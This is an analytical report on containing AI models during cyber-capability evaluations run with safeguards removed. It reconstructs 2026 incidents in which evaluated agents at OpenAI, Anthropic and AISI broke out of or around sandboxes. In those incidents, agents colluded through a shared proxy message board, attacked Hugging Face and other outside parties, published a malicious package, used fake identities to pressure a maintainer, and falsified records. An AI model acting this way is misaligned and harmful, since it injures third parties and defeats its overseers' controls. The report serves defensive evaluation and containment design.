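# Containment controls for AI capability evaluations run without safeguards

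## Why evaluators remove safeguards and what must replace them

A capability evaluation tests the most an AI model can do in a risky field, such as breaking into computers or working with dangerous biology. In tests of ordinary behaviour, by contrast, a refusal often counts as a good result. AI companies run capability evaluations before they release a model, and they also give models to government institutes and specialist firms to evaluate. The results help a company decide which safeguards the public version needs. Safeguards are the protections around a released model: classifiers (separate models that flag or block prohibited inputs, outputs or actions), monitoring for misuse, system prompts (standing instructions the company places before the user's text) and automatic review of the model's actions.

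Those safeguards interfere with the measurement, so evaluators often switch them off. During the test, a model that may be very good at attacking computers has fewer protections than the version customers use, so something else has to limit the harm. In July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models being tested with safeguards switched off had broken into the systems of outside organisations.

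### A capture-the-flag task, step by step

Cybersecurity evaluations usually use capture-the-flag tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which the evaluator gives the model a fictional scenario, tells it that secret information (the flag) is on another machine on the network, and leaves it to find a way in. In one scenario, the model played an employee of an invented company who attacks that company's internal systems.

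A model on its own only produces text, so it needs tools to attack anything. A model that acts over many steps using tools such as a command line is an agent. The software that runs the exercise, called the harness, sends the agent the scenario. The model replies with reasoning and a command, such as one that lists the services a machine offers. The harness executes the command inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to confine what the agent's code can reach, and returns the output. The model then chooses the next command. This continues until the agent submits the right flag or runs out of attempts or budget. One such sequence on one task is a run, and the record of the model's reasoning, its actions and their results is the transcript.

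Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, used a set-up of this kind with Cybench, a collection of 39 tasks from four security competitions. Most models tried every task three times (117 runs per model), with a command line, a Python interpreter and a spending cap of $2.10 per run. The harness compared each submitted string with the true flag and allowed three submissions. The format is attractive largely because nobody has to judge the quality of an answer.

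However, the scoring does not distinguish inability from unwillingness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs before issuing a command, and scored 0%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and scored 9.4%. Neither is a weak agent. On a defensive exercise in the same harness, where the agent investigates a recorded intrusion by searching security logs, Fable earned 88.4% of the points and Sol 91.4%. That exercise is old and public, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training, but the scores at least show that both can use the tools. Kassianik and colleagues call Fable's zero "a policy-filter outcome", which seems right.

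Leaving the refused runs out of the reported figures reverses the ranking of the three models. Sol solved all 11 runs it did not refuse, but its raw score was only 9.4%. GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model, refused 39 runs and solved 77 of the other 78. GPT-5.6 Luna, also smaller than Sol, refused only 10 and solved 93 of the other 107, or 87%. On raw scores, Luna comes first at 79.5%, followed by Terra at 65.8% and then Sol. The runs that a model refuses are not a random sample, and Sol's 11 may have been easy ones, so 100% is not an estimate of its true ability. Still, an evaluator who trusted the raw scores could easily rank the three models in the wrong order.

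A company that chose its safeguards based on scores measured with safeguards on would be reasoning in a circle, because the model would look harmless only because the existing safeguards work. Attackers may find a way around the refusals, or steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run it without classifiers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026 gives the standard justification for removing safeguards during testing. To estimate the model's maximal capability and design safeguards to match, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, without its production classifiers.

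### External safeguards and safety training

"Without safeguards" can describe two different conditions. In one, an evaluator removes the classifiers, monitoring and system prompts, which are outside the model, and leaves the model itself unchanged. In the other, the safety training that makes the model decline requests is also absent. Because that training is in the weights, a company has to produce a separate version, usually called "helpful-only", that it has trained not to refuse.

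Anthropic says its July 2026 cases involved the first condition. The models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training, and were not the helpful-only versions the company sometimes uses in testing. OpenAI's case is harder to classify. GPT-5.6 Sol ran without classifiers and "with reduced safeguards", while the other model was an internal research prototype. OpenAI says research workloads often lack production safeguards, among which it counts both classifiers and model training, but it does not say how much safety training the prototype had.

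If evaluators leave safety training in place, the model may keep refusing, and its score will then fall short of its maximum capability by an unknown amount. The harness that Kassianik and colleagues used recorded a refusal when either the model's text matched a list of apologetic phrases or the provider's service reported a content filter. An evaluator who sees only the total number of refusals can't tell which layer produced them, or whether switching off the classifier would be enough to stop them.

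Safety training does something to restrain harm, but probably less than one would hope. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) reports 800 runs, in which eight models each attempted 20 challenges five times. In 18 of those runs, the model refused because it noticed signs of a real production environment. GPT-5.2 had the highest refusal rate, at 62%, but only 13 of its refusals were for that reason. A model can therefore refuse often and still be poor at telling a live target from an exercise, which is the one judgement that would help if a sandbox leaked.

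Removing a model's refusals does not always raise its score. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared four openly available models with versions that third parties had altered to refuse less, using 30 small vulnerability-analysis tasks and five runs of each. The altered version of Google's Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 14.0% of runs, compared with 0.7% for the original, and a second Gemma pair showed a similar gap. But the altered Qwen model did worse than its original (2.0% compared with 5.3%), and the altered Llama could not keep to the command format the harness required.

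The Gemma 31B runs contained no visible refusals in either version, and the gap between the versions also appeared on ordinary coding tasks, so the alteration changed more than the model's willingness to attack. These are fairly small models with amateur modifications, and the results may have little bearing on a helpful-only model that a large laboratory trains with care. Still, they give evaluators a reason to read the transcripts of failed runs before blaming refusals for a low score.

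### Does containment count as a compensating control?

In computer security, a compensating control is a protection that replaces one an organisation cannot use. The glossary entry *compensating controls*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines them as controls used in place of those in NIST's standard baselines that provide "equivalent or comparable protection".

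The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), which sets security rules for businesses that handle payment cards, is stricter. It allows a compensating control only where a legitimate and documented constraint keeps a business from meeting a requirement as written. The substitute must meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement and provide a similar level of defence. It must also go beyond what the rules already require for the same item and address any additional risk created by the missing control.

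In the standard's own example of a failure, an administrator sends passwords over a network unencrypted. A business cannot make up for this by requiring complex passwords or locking accounts after failed guesses, because those measures, though good, do not stop someone from intercepting a password on its way.

Evaluators easily meet the condition about constraints because, although they choose to switch off the classifiers, they could not take the measurement otherwise. The label fits their intent less well. Containment limits what a dangerous output can affect but, unlike a classifier, does not stop the output itself.

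For an agent that attacks test machines, the difference may not matter much. An attack does harm through its effect on somebody's computer, so one that reaches only machines set up for the purpose harms nobody. The council accepts one arrangement that is close to a sealed evaluation. When a supplier has not yet issued a fix for a flaw, a business may compensate by segmenting its network, restricting which devices can reach the vulnerable interface and monitoring all traffic to it. Containment can therefore offer comparable protection here, as long as nothing escapes it.

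In a biology evaluation, by contrast, the answer itself can be the hazard, as when a model correctly gives the steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure. The staff who grade the answer see it, and it stays in the transcript afterwards. A deployed classifier would have tried to block it before anyone read it. Network isolation, like the control in the password example, doesn't address this risk. It stops the model's code from sending the answer to the internet, but it doesn't stop a person from remembering the answer or copying it out.

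It would help to limit who may open the transcripts and how long anyone keeps them, and to use machine grading where the task permits. The problem extends beyond biology, because the transcript of a successful cyber run may contain a working attack. David and Gervais partly addressed this in the design of their tasks. When an agent had to prove that a flaw could be triggered, its evidence had to be redacted and unusable against third parties, and their harness redacted the records again before publication. These measures protect the public better than they guard against a curious staff member.

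The council's rule about going beyond existing requirements is perhaps the most awkward for the AI companies. OpenAI ran its cyber evaluations in a research environment that also served ordinary training and evaluation work, with network rules that varied by workload. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. A sandbox that a workload would have had even with classifiers does not compensate for their absence. Reviewing transcripts afterwards does not make up for it either. The card standard says that a compensating control cannot make up for a requirement missed in the past, and the same reasoning applies to a monitor that nobody was running at the time.

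Cyber evaluations also carry additional risk because, as Anthropic points out, they reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times. Substitute controls that only matched the deployed safeguards might therefore be too weak, because the model is under more pressure to misbehave during testing than in customer use.

Someone must also check the controls that replace the safeguards. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's June 2026 notice, *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, an assessor who helped design a control may not assess it. In its practices for outside evaluators, Anthropic asks for thorough testing of the sandbox but leaves that testing to the organisation that runs the evaluation.

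### What removal costs

OpenAI has measured some of the protection lost when evaluators remove safeguards. After the July incident, it built an evaluation that measures a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure outside the scope (the targets, actions and networks that the evaluator permits) while working on ExploitGym. With the production harness and system prompt, that propensity could fall to less than 1% of its level under the light, generic kind of system prompt that OpenAI uses when it evaluates research models. The report attributes this harness to ChatGPT in one passage and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another.

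OpenAI also tested its automatic review on a set of runs from the incident. In this review, a second model examines any action that needs elevated permissions before the harness executes it, and either blocks the action or asks the user. OpenAI found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

OpenAI ran these retrospective tests itself and calls them preliminary. It did so after an embarrassing incident, when it had an obvious interest in showing that its products were safer than its laboratory. "Can drop" describes a favourable case. The report doesn't give the number of runs in the comparison, and because the harness and the prompt changed together, their effects can't be separated. As for automatic review, flagging an action in hindsight is weaker than stopping it at the time, and an unattended evaluation has no user to ask. Anthropic goes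 further and says that its deployed safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its own cases, but it gives no figures.

Even a tenfold reduction, rather than a hundredfold one, would be a lot to give up, and evaluators may not have to give up all of it. OpenAI says that its production classifiers would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe. That is reassuring about the product, but evaluators can't use classifiers that block the answers they need to measure. They could still use a system prompt that tells the model to stay within bounds, since a model could obey it and still solve the task. OpenAI does not report the ExploitGym score under the production prompt. If the score held up, the evaluators removed more safeguards than the measurement required.

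Classifiers and prompts were missing, and OpenAI also lifted an ordinary product limit for some of its agents by giving them far more reasoning tokens (the units of text that a model processes) than its public products allow.

Anthropic now asks outside evaluators of its unreleased models to adopt replacement controls, and most of the right-hand column below comes from its list. The entries on hazardous text, usage and safety training go beyond that list. The API in the first row is the interface the harness uses to reach the model. A kill condition is an event or threshold, fixed before a run, that ends the run without waiting for a human decision.

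| Protection missing during the evaluation | Control meant to replace it |
|---|---|
| Classifier that blocks dangerous actions | Hardened sandbox with no internet access, connected only to the model's API, with the API keys outside it |
| Classifier that blocks dangerous text | Limits on who may read and keep transcripts; redaction |
| Production system prompt | Instructions in every task prompt on permitted targets, actions and networks |
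| Misuse monitoring on the public service | Live monitoring of the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic |
| Automatic review of risky actions | Kill condition that ends the run when the agent leaves its scope, with an alert to a human |
| Usage limits of the public product | Fixed ceilings on tokens, time and number of runs |
| Safety training (absent only in helpful-only models) | No direct substitute; the other controls have to carry more of the load |

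## How evaluation containment failed in 2026

Between January and July 2026, agents running without classifiers in cyber evaluations for OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) broke into third-party systems or tried to. OpenAI's agents broke through a boundary the company had meant to keep closed. Anthropic's agents used an internet connection left open by mistake, while AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

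### OpenAI: a breach through the package proxy

OpenAI ran each agent in its own isolated environment, without direct internet access. The agents could still install software through a package proxy, an internal server that fetches packages from the internet for them. They all used the same server, and many used the same credential (a password, key or access token) to access it.

The trouble began in training. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. According to OpenAI, it tried to get out through the proxy, failed, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later, another training agent deliberately left a note on the proxy asking for a file it needed. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, so agents that were supposed to work alone ended up using the proxy as a message board. The shared credential was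 enough to let them do this without exploiting a software flaw.

By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the proxy to reach the internet. The same day, agents in a separate research workload found six exposed user credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and used them to write to its platform. At about this time, an internal team noticed some of the message-board activity and forbidden internet access. OpenAI now concedes that it could have responded sooner to early signals.

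Evaluation agents became involved on 26 June, when a group working on ExploitGym used another flaw to gain administrator rights over the proxy. A security tool raised an alert the next day and responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The agents kept their access until they overloaded the server late on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered the compromise, rebuilt the proxy, withdrew the shared credential from new workloads and reported the flaw to the vendor. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, while incident response leaders still did not know what the message board was or why it mattered.

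The rebuilt proxy went into service early on 6 July and failed less than two days later, when agents reached a public website just after midnight on 8 July (UTC). On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked one agent that had already taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox, but the agent got round them through the proxy.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to a new message board. Early the next morning, agents used a flaw in Hugging Face's dataset processing to read internal files from a production server, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. They went from one compromised worker (a process that handles datasets) to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

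According to OpenAI, its agents ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging service, and read private data. One agent modified a private source repository and proposed a change, which never reached production. Outside Hugging Face, agents stored material in someone's account at a company OpenAI does not name, and broke into an application that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

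Hugging Face noticed an intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The same day, agents were taking over parts of its research infrastructure, where they read 956 entries from a store of secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI staff linked the agents' activity to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, when they found credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

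The best figures for the scale of the attack come from an outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reconstructed the events of 7 to 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% were instances of OpenAI's internal research prototype and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

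The two accounts differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI says it was solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the right flags within hours of setting up the board. But the agents had inferred from the ExploitGym paper that a scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how that scorer worked. As far as the reviewers could tell, OpenAI was not using such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

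It is also unclear what ended the attack. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them but don't know which one. Activity had already fallen a long way when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. If nobody at OpenAI stopped the agents on 12 July because of the attack, luck limited the damage at least as much as containment did.

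### Anthropic and Irregular: a connection left open

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and had reviewed 141,006 runs by 30 July. In six of them, Claude had broken into the production systems of three outside organisations.

All six runs used environments from Irregular, a contractor that builds and helps to run cyber evaluations. The environments were supposed to have no internet access, and the prompt told the model that they had none. Anthropic says that neither company knew the connection was open, and attributes it to a misunderstanding between them. Claude got into the organisations' systems with basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords. The earliest of these runs was in April. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not detected anything.

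Three models were involved, and they responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

Four of the six runs were by Claude Opus 4.7, all against the same company, whose name was nearly identical to the fictional target's. In each run the model eventually recognised that the company's systems were real but did not stop for that reason. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. According to Anthropic's later alignment assessment, in the most aggressive run the model also downloaded all the users' email addresses, copied chat histories and deleted a user's account.

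Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Early in its reasoning, the model noted that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation and did not seriously reconsider. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them, which would make the harm less serious. However, one of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter the company's live database.

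The third model was an internal research model. The environment shut down its target machine after 24 hours, partway through the evaluation. While looking for a replacement, the model scanned roughly 9,000 addresses and broke into a real company's application, having concluded that it was inside a replica of the internet. It later recognised that the company was real and stopped.

In July, Anthropic took this last case as tentative evidence that newer models respond more appropriately. It has since replayed the transcript from the point where the model recognised the company, letting the model continue for up to ten actions. The model backed off in only 5.5% of the replays. Anthropic notes that a model with a small chance of stopping at each step might still stop eventually, but the original decision to stop seems to owe more to chance than to judgement.

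The total of six runs was also too low. Anthropic's July search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts that staff found in August while collecting material for METR. These included a seventh run, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented it from quitting. It tried to quit seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine, collected credentials, changed settings and read one person's private information.

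Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. The result is fairly reassuring, although the first search had also relied on an AI system to find incidents.

### AISI: internet access by design

AISI is the British government body that tests frontier models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models, which AISI carried out to compare an old and a new cyber range (a simulated network for agents to attack). Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions similar to a human attacker's. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

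Agents took 19 actions that AISI had not sanctioned, all between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. This suggests that Mythos 5 may be more likely to take such actions, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and later agents found and used them.

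In the most serious episode, the agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve its change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files directly to people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code.

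A human maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public, suspicious of the code, opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it acknowledges that some actions had limited effects. It also says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant, not because of any technical barrier.

AISI's security team noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff had ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox. This is accurate, but the sandbox was protecting AISI from the agents, and people on GitHub were unprotected even without an escape.

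The first of these actions came four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

### How long discovery took

AISI's incident came to light within days, while some of Anthropic's went unnoticed for months.

| Case | First known unsanctioned action outside | Evaluator's discovery | What led to it |
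|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitGym | 8 July | 19–20 July | An internal security alert, then contact with Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April (the earliest) | 24 July | A review of old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January | August | Gathering transcripts for METR |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | An alert about anonymised traffic |

The OpenAI row omits the internet access that training agents had gained in May. Anthropic's delays are more worrying because its models could keep attacking outsiders from January to July, and nobody noticed at Anthropic, Irregular or the two victims Anthropic could contact. The delay might have been even longer if OpenAI had not disclosed its own breach.

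### The dispute over cause

Anthropic at first put most of the blame on the set-up. In its July report, the company called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay more in the environment around the models than in what the models were disposed to do. Anthropic argued that the models had been misinformed about their internet access and so believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they met were simulated. If that was right, closing the connection and correcting the prompt would fix most of the problem.

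By 31 August, Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The first was motivated reasoning, in which the models seemed to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue. The second was a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. In its later assessment, Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

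The strongest evidence for that change of mind comes from Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the PyPI run, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the real internet, but something about the context of the task kept it from doing so.

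Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, changing the evidence about whether the target was real. With stronger signs that it was, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the sandbox stayed at around 45%. If the model had taken those actions because it mistakenly believed the target was simulated, they should have become less common. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

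These experiments have weaknesses, many of which Anthropic points out. Replays start partway through a transcript, when the model is already heading toward bad behavior, another model invents some of the computer output, and AI graders classify most of the results. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity for signs that it privately doubted the simulation story, and considers the results inconclusive. The comparison between altered and unaltered replays is stronger evidence, since the same distortions affect both.

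Anthropic did not specify in any of its prompts which systems were in scope. When it replayed the Opus 4.7 run unchanged, the model acted against the real company about 69% of the time, including runs in which it only read the company's pages. The rate fell to about 23% with a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted, and to zero with a firm prohibition from the operator. Opus 4.7 had identified the company as real but treated its access as permitted, so a sentence in the prompt might have been enough to stop it.

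After Anthropic changed the internal research model's instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, the model gave up in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone. The early Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times and presumably would have succeeded if the command had worked. The models' dispositions alone probably do not explain these two cases.

However, a reminder to stay within scope can lose much of its effect within a few turns. Anthropic inserted one at various points in the Mythos 5 transcript. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder. The PyPI run lasted for 1,881 actions. A scope statement at the start of a run that long takes little effort and is worth including, but an evaluator shouldn't count on the model still following it at the end.

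The mistaken-belief explanation fits OpenAI's incident least well. The instructions told ExploitGym agents to use one specified vulnerability and warned that other approaches would fail. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents discussed this rule at length and put enormous effort into getting around it. They knew that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the other agents. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part.

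OpenAI accepts that this was misaligned behaviour, but describes it as an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. That description is difficult to accept given OpenAI's own chronology. Agents were misusing the proxy in May, took it over in June and broke out through it again in July after a rebuild. OpenAI also found that in one of the training runs behind the prototype, the model probed outside its permitted bounds more often as training went on, and was sometimes rewarded for it. Behaviour reinforced in this way is likely to recur in other circumstances.

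Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with deliberately easy exploits, to test models' willingness to attack rather than their skill. None of its current production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained on flawed tasks, where cheating earned rewards, did so in 38% of runs. This shows that such training can be enough to make a model attack, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI's prototype went wrong for the same reason.

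Models also behave differently in the same environment. In a simulated version of the capture-the-flag incidents, where the only solution lay outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The absolute rates are probably too high, since the system running the test tries to provoke bad behaviour. The results are also harder to interpret because any model that concluded it was in a simulation was correct.

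AISI considers both kinds of cause important. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. In others, the agent had the instructions it needed for the intended solution but still exceeded its scope. AISI does not yet know when, or to what extent, the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

The two explanations conflict less than Anthropic implied in July. A sealed environment would have kept the Irregular runs away from outsiders whatever the models were inclined to do, and Anthropic still believes it would have prevented those incidents. The models' inclinations matter most when containment fails, as OpenAI's did. Evaluators test a new model partly because nobody yet knows how it will behave, so it would be unwise to design containment that relies on the model stopping by itself.

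### How independent the investigations were

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's containment failure comes from OpenAI, and Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to verify its account. OpenAI set their review period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the misuse during training in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. The agreed questions covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated, but not how well the safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended or how well OpenAI responded. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's technical report before it was published and did not try to confirm its claims.

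Their access was limited too. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits and had no direct access to its infrastructure. They could not query the internal prototype, the model that did most of the damage, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. For the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The counts of agents and messages are therefore fairly reliable, at least for that week.

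The reviewers' interpretation of what the agents were thinking is less certain. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the reviewers had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do most of the reading. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They also found that agents had falsified parts of the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts, though only in small and obvious tests.

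OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published review. It limited the reviewers to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in their private report, and withheld some details of how the prototype had been trained and used. The reviewers state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted around $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

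Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and their candour counts in their favour. Still, reviewers who need an invitation to investigate the next incident have a reason to be gentle about this one. OpenAI also engaged CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers, not acting as an independent investigator.

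Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR on what look like better terms. The investigation will run for an initial eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. AISI also intends to commission a review from METR, but was still settling the review's scope when it disclosed its incident. If both reviews go ahead, METR will have examined every case, though it depends on good working relationships with the companies it investigates.

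## Isolating the host and the network

A sandbox has one boundary between the agent's code and the computer that runs it (the host), and another between the host and the rest of the network. An agent can cross the network boundary without breaking into the host, as Anthropic's and AISI's agents did when they attacked outsiders over connections that were already open. OpenAI's agents eventually broke through both boundaries.

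AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from August 2025, classifies sandbox isolation by tooling (which tools the model may use, and whether it may execute code), host and network. Evaluators choose a level for each according to the risk of the evaluation. AISI also released software for three set-ups, from ordinary containers to full virtual machines, and helped METR and others adopt it.

### From the harness to the host

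Suppose an agent lists the files in a directory. The harness reads the model's request, finds the tool it names and passes the command into the sandbox. A new process starts there and requests the list from the kernel, and the harness returns the output to the model. The kernel is the core of the operating system. It controls the disk, the memory and the network card, and programs have to go through it to use any of them. Each request to the kernel is a system call.

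AISI designed its evaluation software, Inspect, to run outside the sandbox and send commands into it. According to AISI, everything that happens inside is therefore "explicitly allowed and initiated by Inspect". This is true of the first command but slightly overstated after that, because a script the agent has written can start other programs without a further command from Inspect.

The separation also depends on how evaluators write their tools. AISI's *Sandboxing*, a page of the Inspect manual, explains that a tool call runs in the same process as the evaluation, while work such as shell commands goes to the sandbox. If an evaluator writes a tool that executes the model's Python code and forgets to send that code to the sandbox, the code runs on the evaluator's machine, however strong the sandbox is.

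The harness must also read whatever the sandbox sends back. In 2025, AISI described an injection attack on Inspect by a sandboxed agent as a possible future threat. By summer 2026, OpenAI had found models trying to inject malicious code into the container of the evaluator that graded them. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to falsify the record affected the logs that its graders and monitors read.

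### Containers and virtual machines

On 1 July 2026, a week before the ExploitGym agents reached the internet through the rebuilt proxy, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj gave a public talk on building sandboxes for agents. The Stack, a technology news site, later reported his comparison of the options.

The simplest setup lets the agent run ordinary processes on the host. This is fast, but the agent's code then interacts directly with the host's kernel and can try to exploit any flaw in it.

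A container restricts what a process can see and use. On Linux, namespaces hide other processes, files and networks, control groups cap processor time and memory, and a filter called seccomp can block selected system calls. But every container on a machine uses the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can give an agent control of the whole machine, including any other containers on it. gVisor, an open-source tool developed at Google, reduces this exposure by intercepting many system calls before they reach the host's kernel. The agent would probably have to compromise gVisor first and then the host.

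A virtual machine has its own kernel, which the processor helps to keep separate from the host's. Bhardwaj favoured microVMs, stripped-down virtual machines that start quickly enough for each sandbox to have its own. An agent that takes over a microVM's kernel controls only that microVM. To reach the host, it must exploit another flaw in the virtualisation software or in the virtual disks and network cards that the software provides. Bhardwaj claimed only that escape took a much harder chain of exploits, not that it was impossible.

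On 19 July, agents at OpenAI noticed that the machine they were running on had a recently published kernel flaw. They used it to get out of a container, took administrator control of the machine and moved on to others connected to it. An update might have prevented this, since the flaw was public. But updates don't help against flaws that nobody has reported, and newer models are good at finding flaws. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model released in September, found several vulnerabilities in a hardened operating system during testing and combined them to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

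Some practitioners had already given up on containers for this purpose. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, written by a specialist in Linux and containers, says that "containers don't contain" because of kernel vulnerabilities. It adds that user namespaces, a common remedy that limits a process's administrator rights to its own container, may make things worse.

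Containers also have weak points outside the kernel. In March 2026, AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tasks in which an agent has to read a file outside its container. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports 18 scenarios, covering the kernel, the runtime (the program that sets up each container) and the orchestration software that manages many containers. Some involve software flaws and others configuration mistakes, such as giving a container more privileges than it needs. AISI ran the containers inside virtual machines, so an agent that escaped its container would still be inside another sandbox.

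There is less evidence that virtual machines would contain a frontier model that tried to escape. AISI's agents ran in virtual machines in July and none escaped, but AISI found that none tried. OpenAI's record is a little more informative. On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, so the inner layer had failed. OpenAI does not report that either agent reached the physical machine underneath.

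The details OpenAI published in August about the kernel flaw and the two virtual machines show that the design of the sandboxes was part of the problem. The Stack had concluded otherwise in July from OpenAI's early statements, but its conclusion holds only for the route to the internet, which went through the package proxy. OpenAI also had to order all workloads in its research container service into microVMs on 20 July, so the design Bhardwaj had recommended three weeks earlier was evidently not yet in use everywhere.

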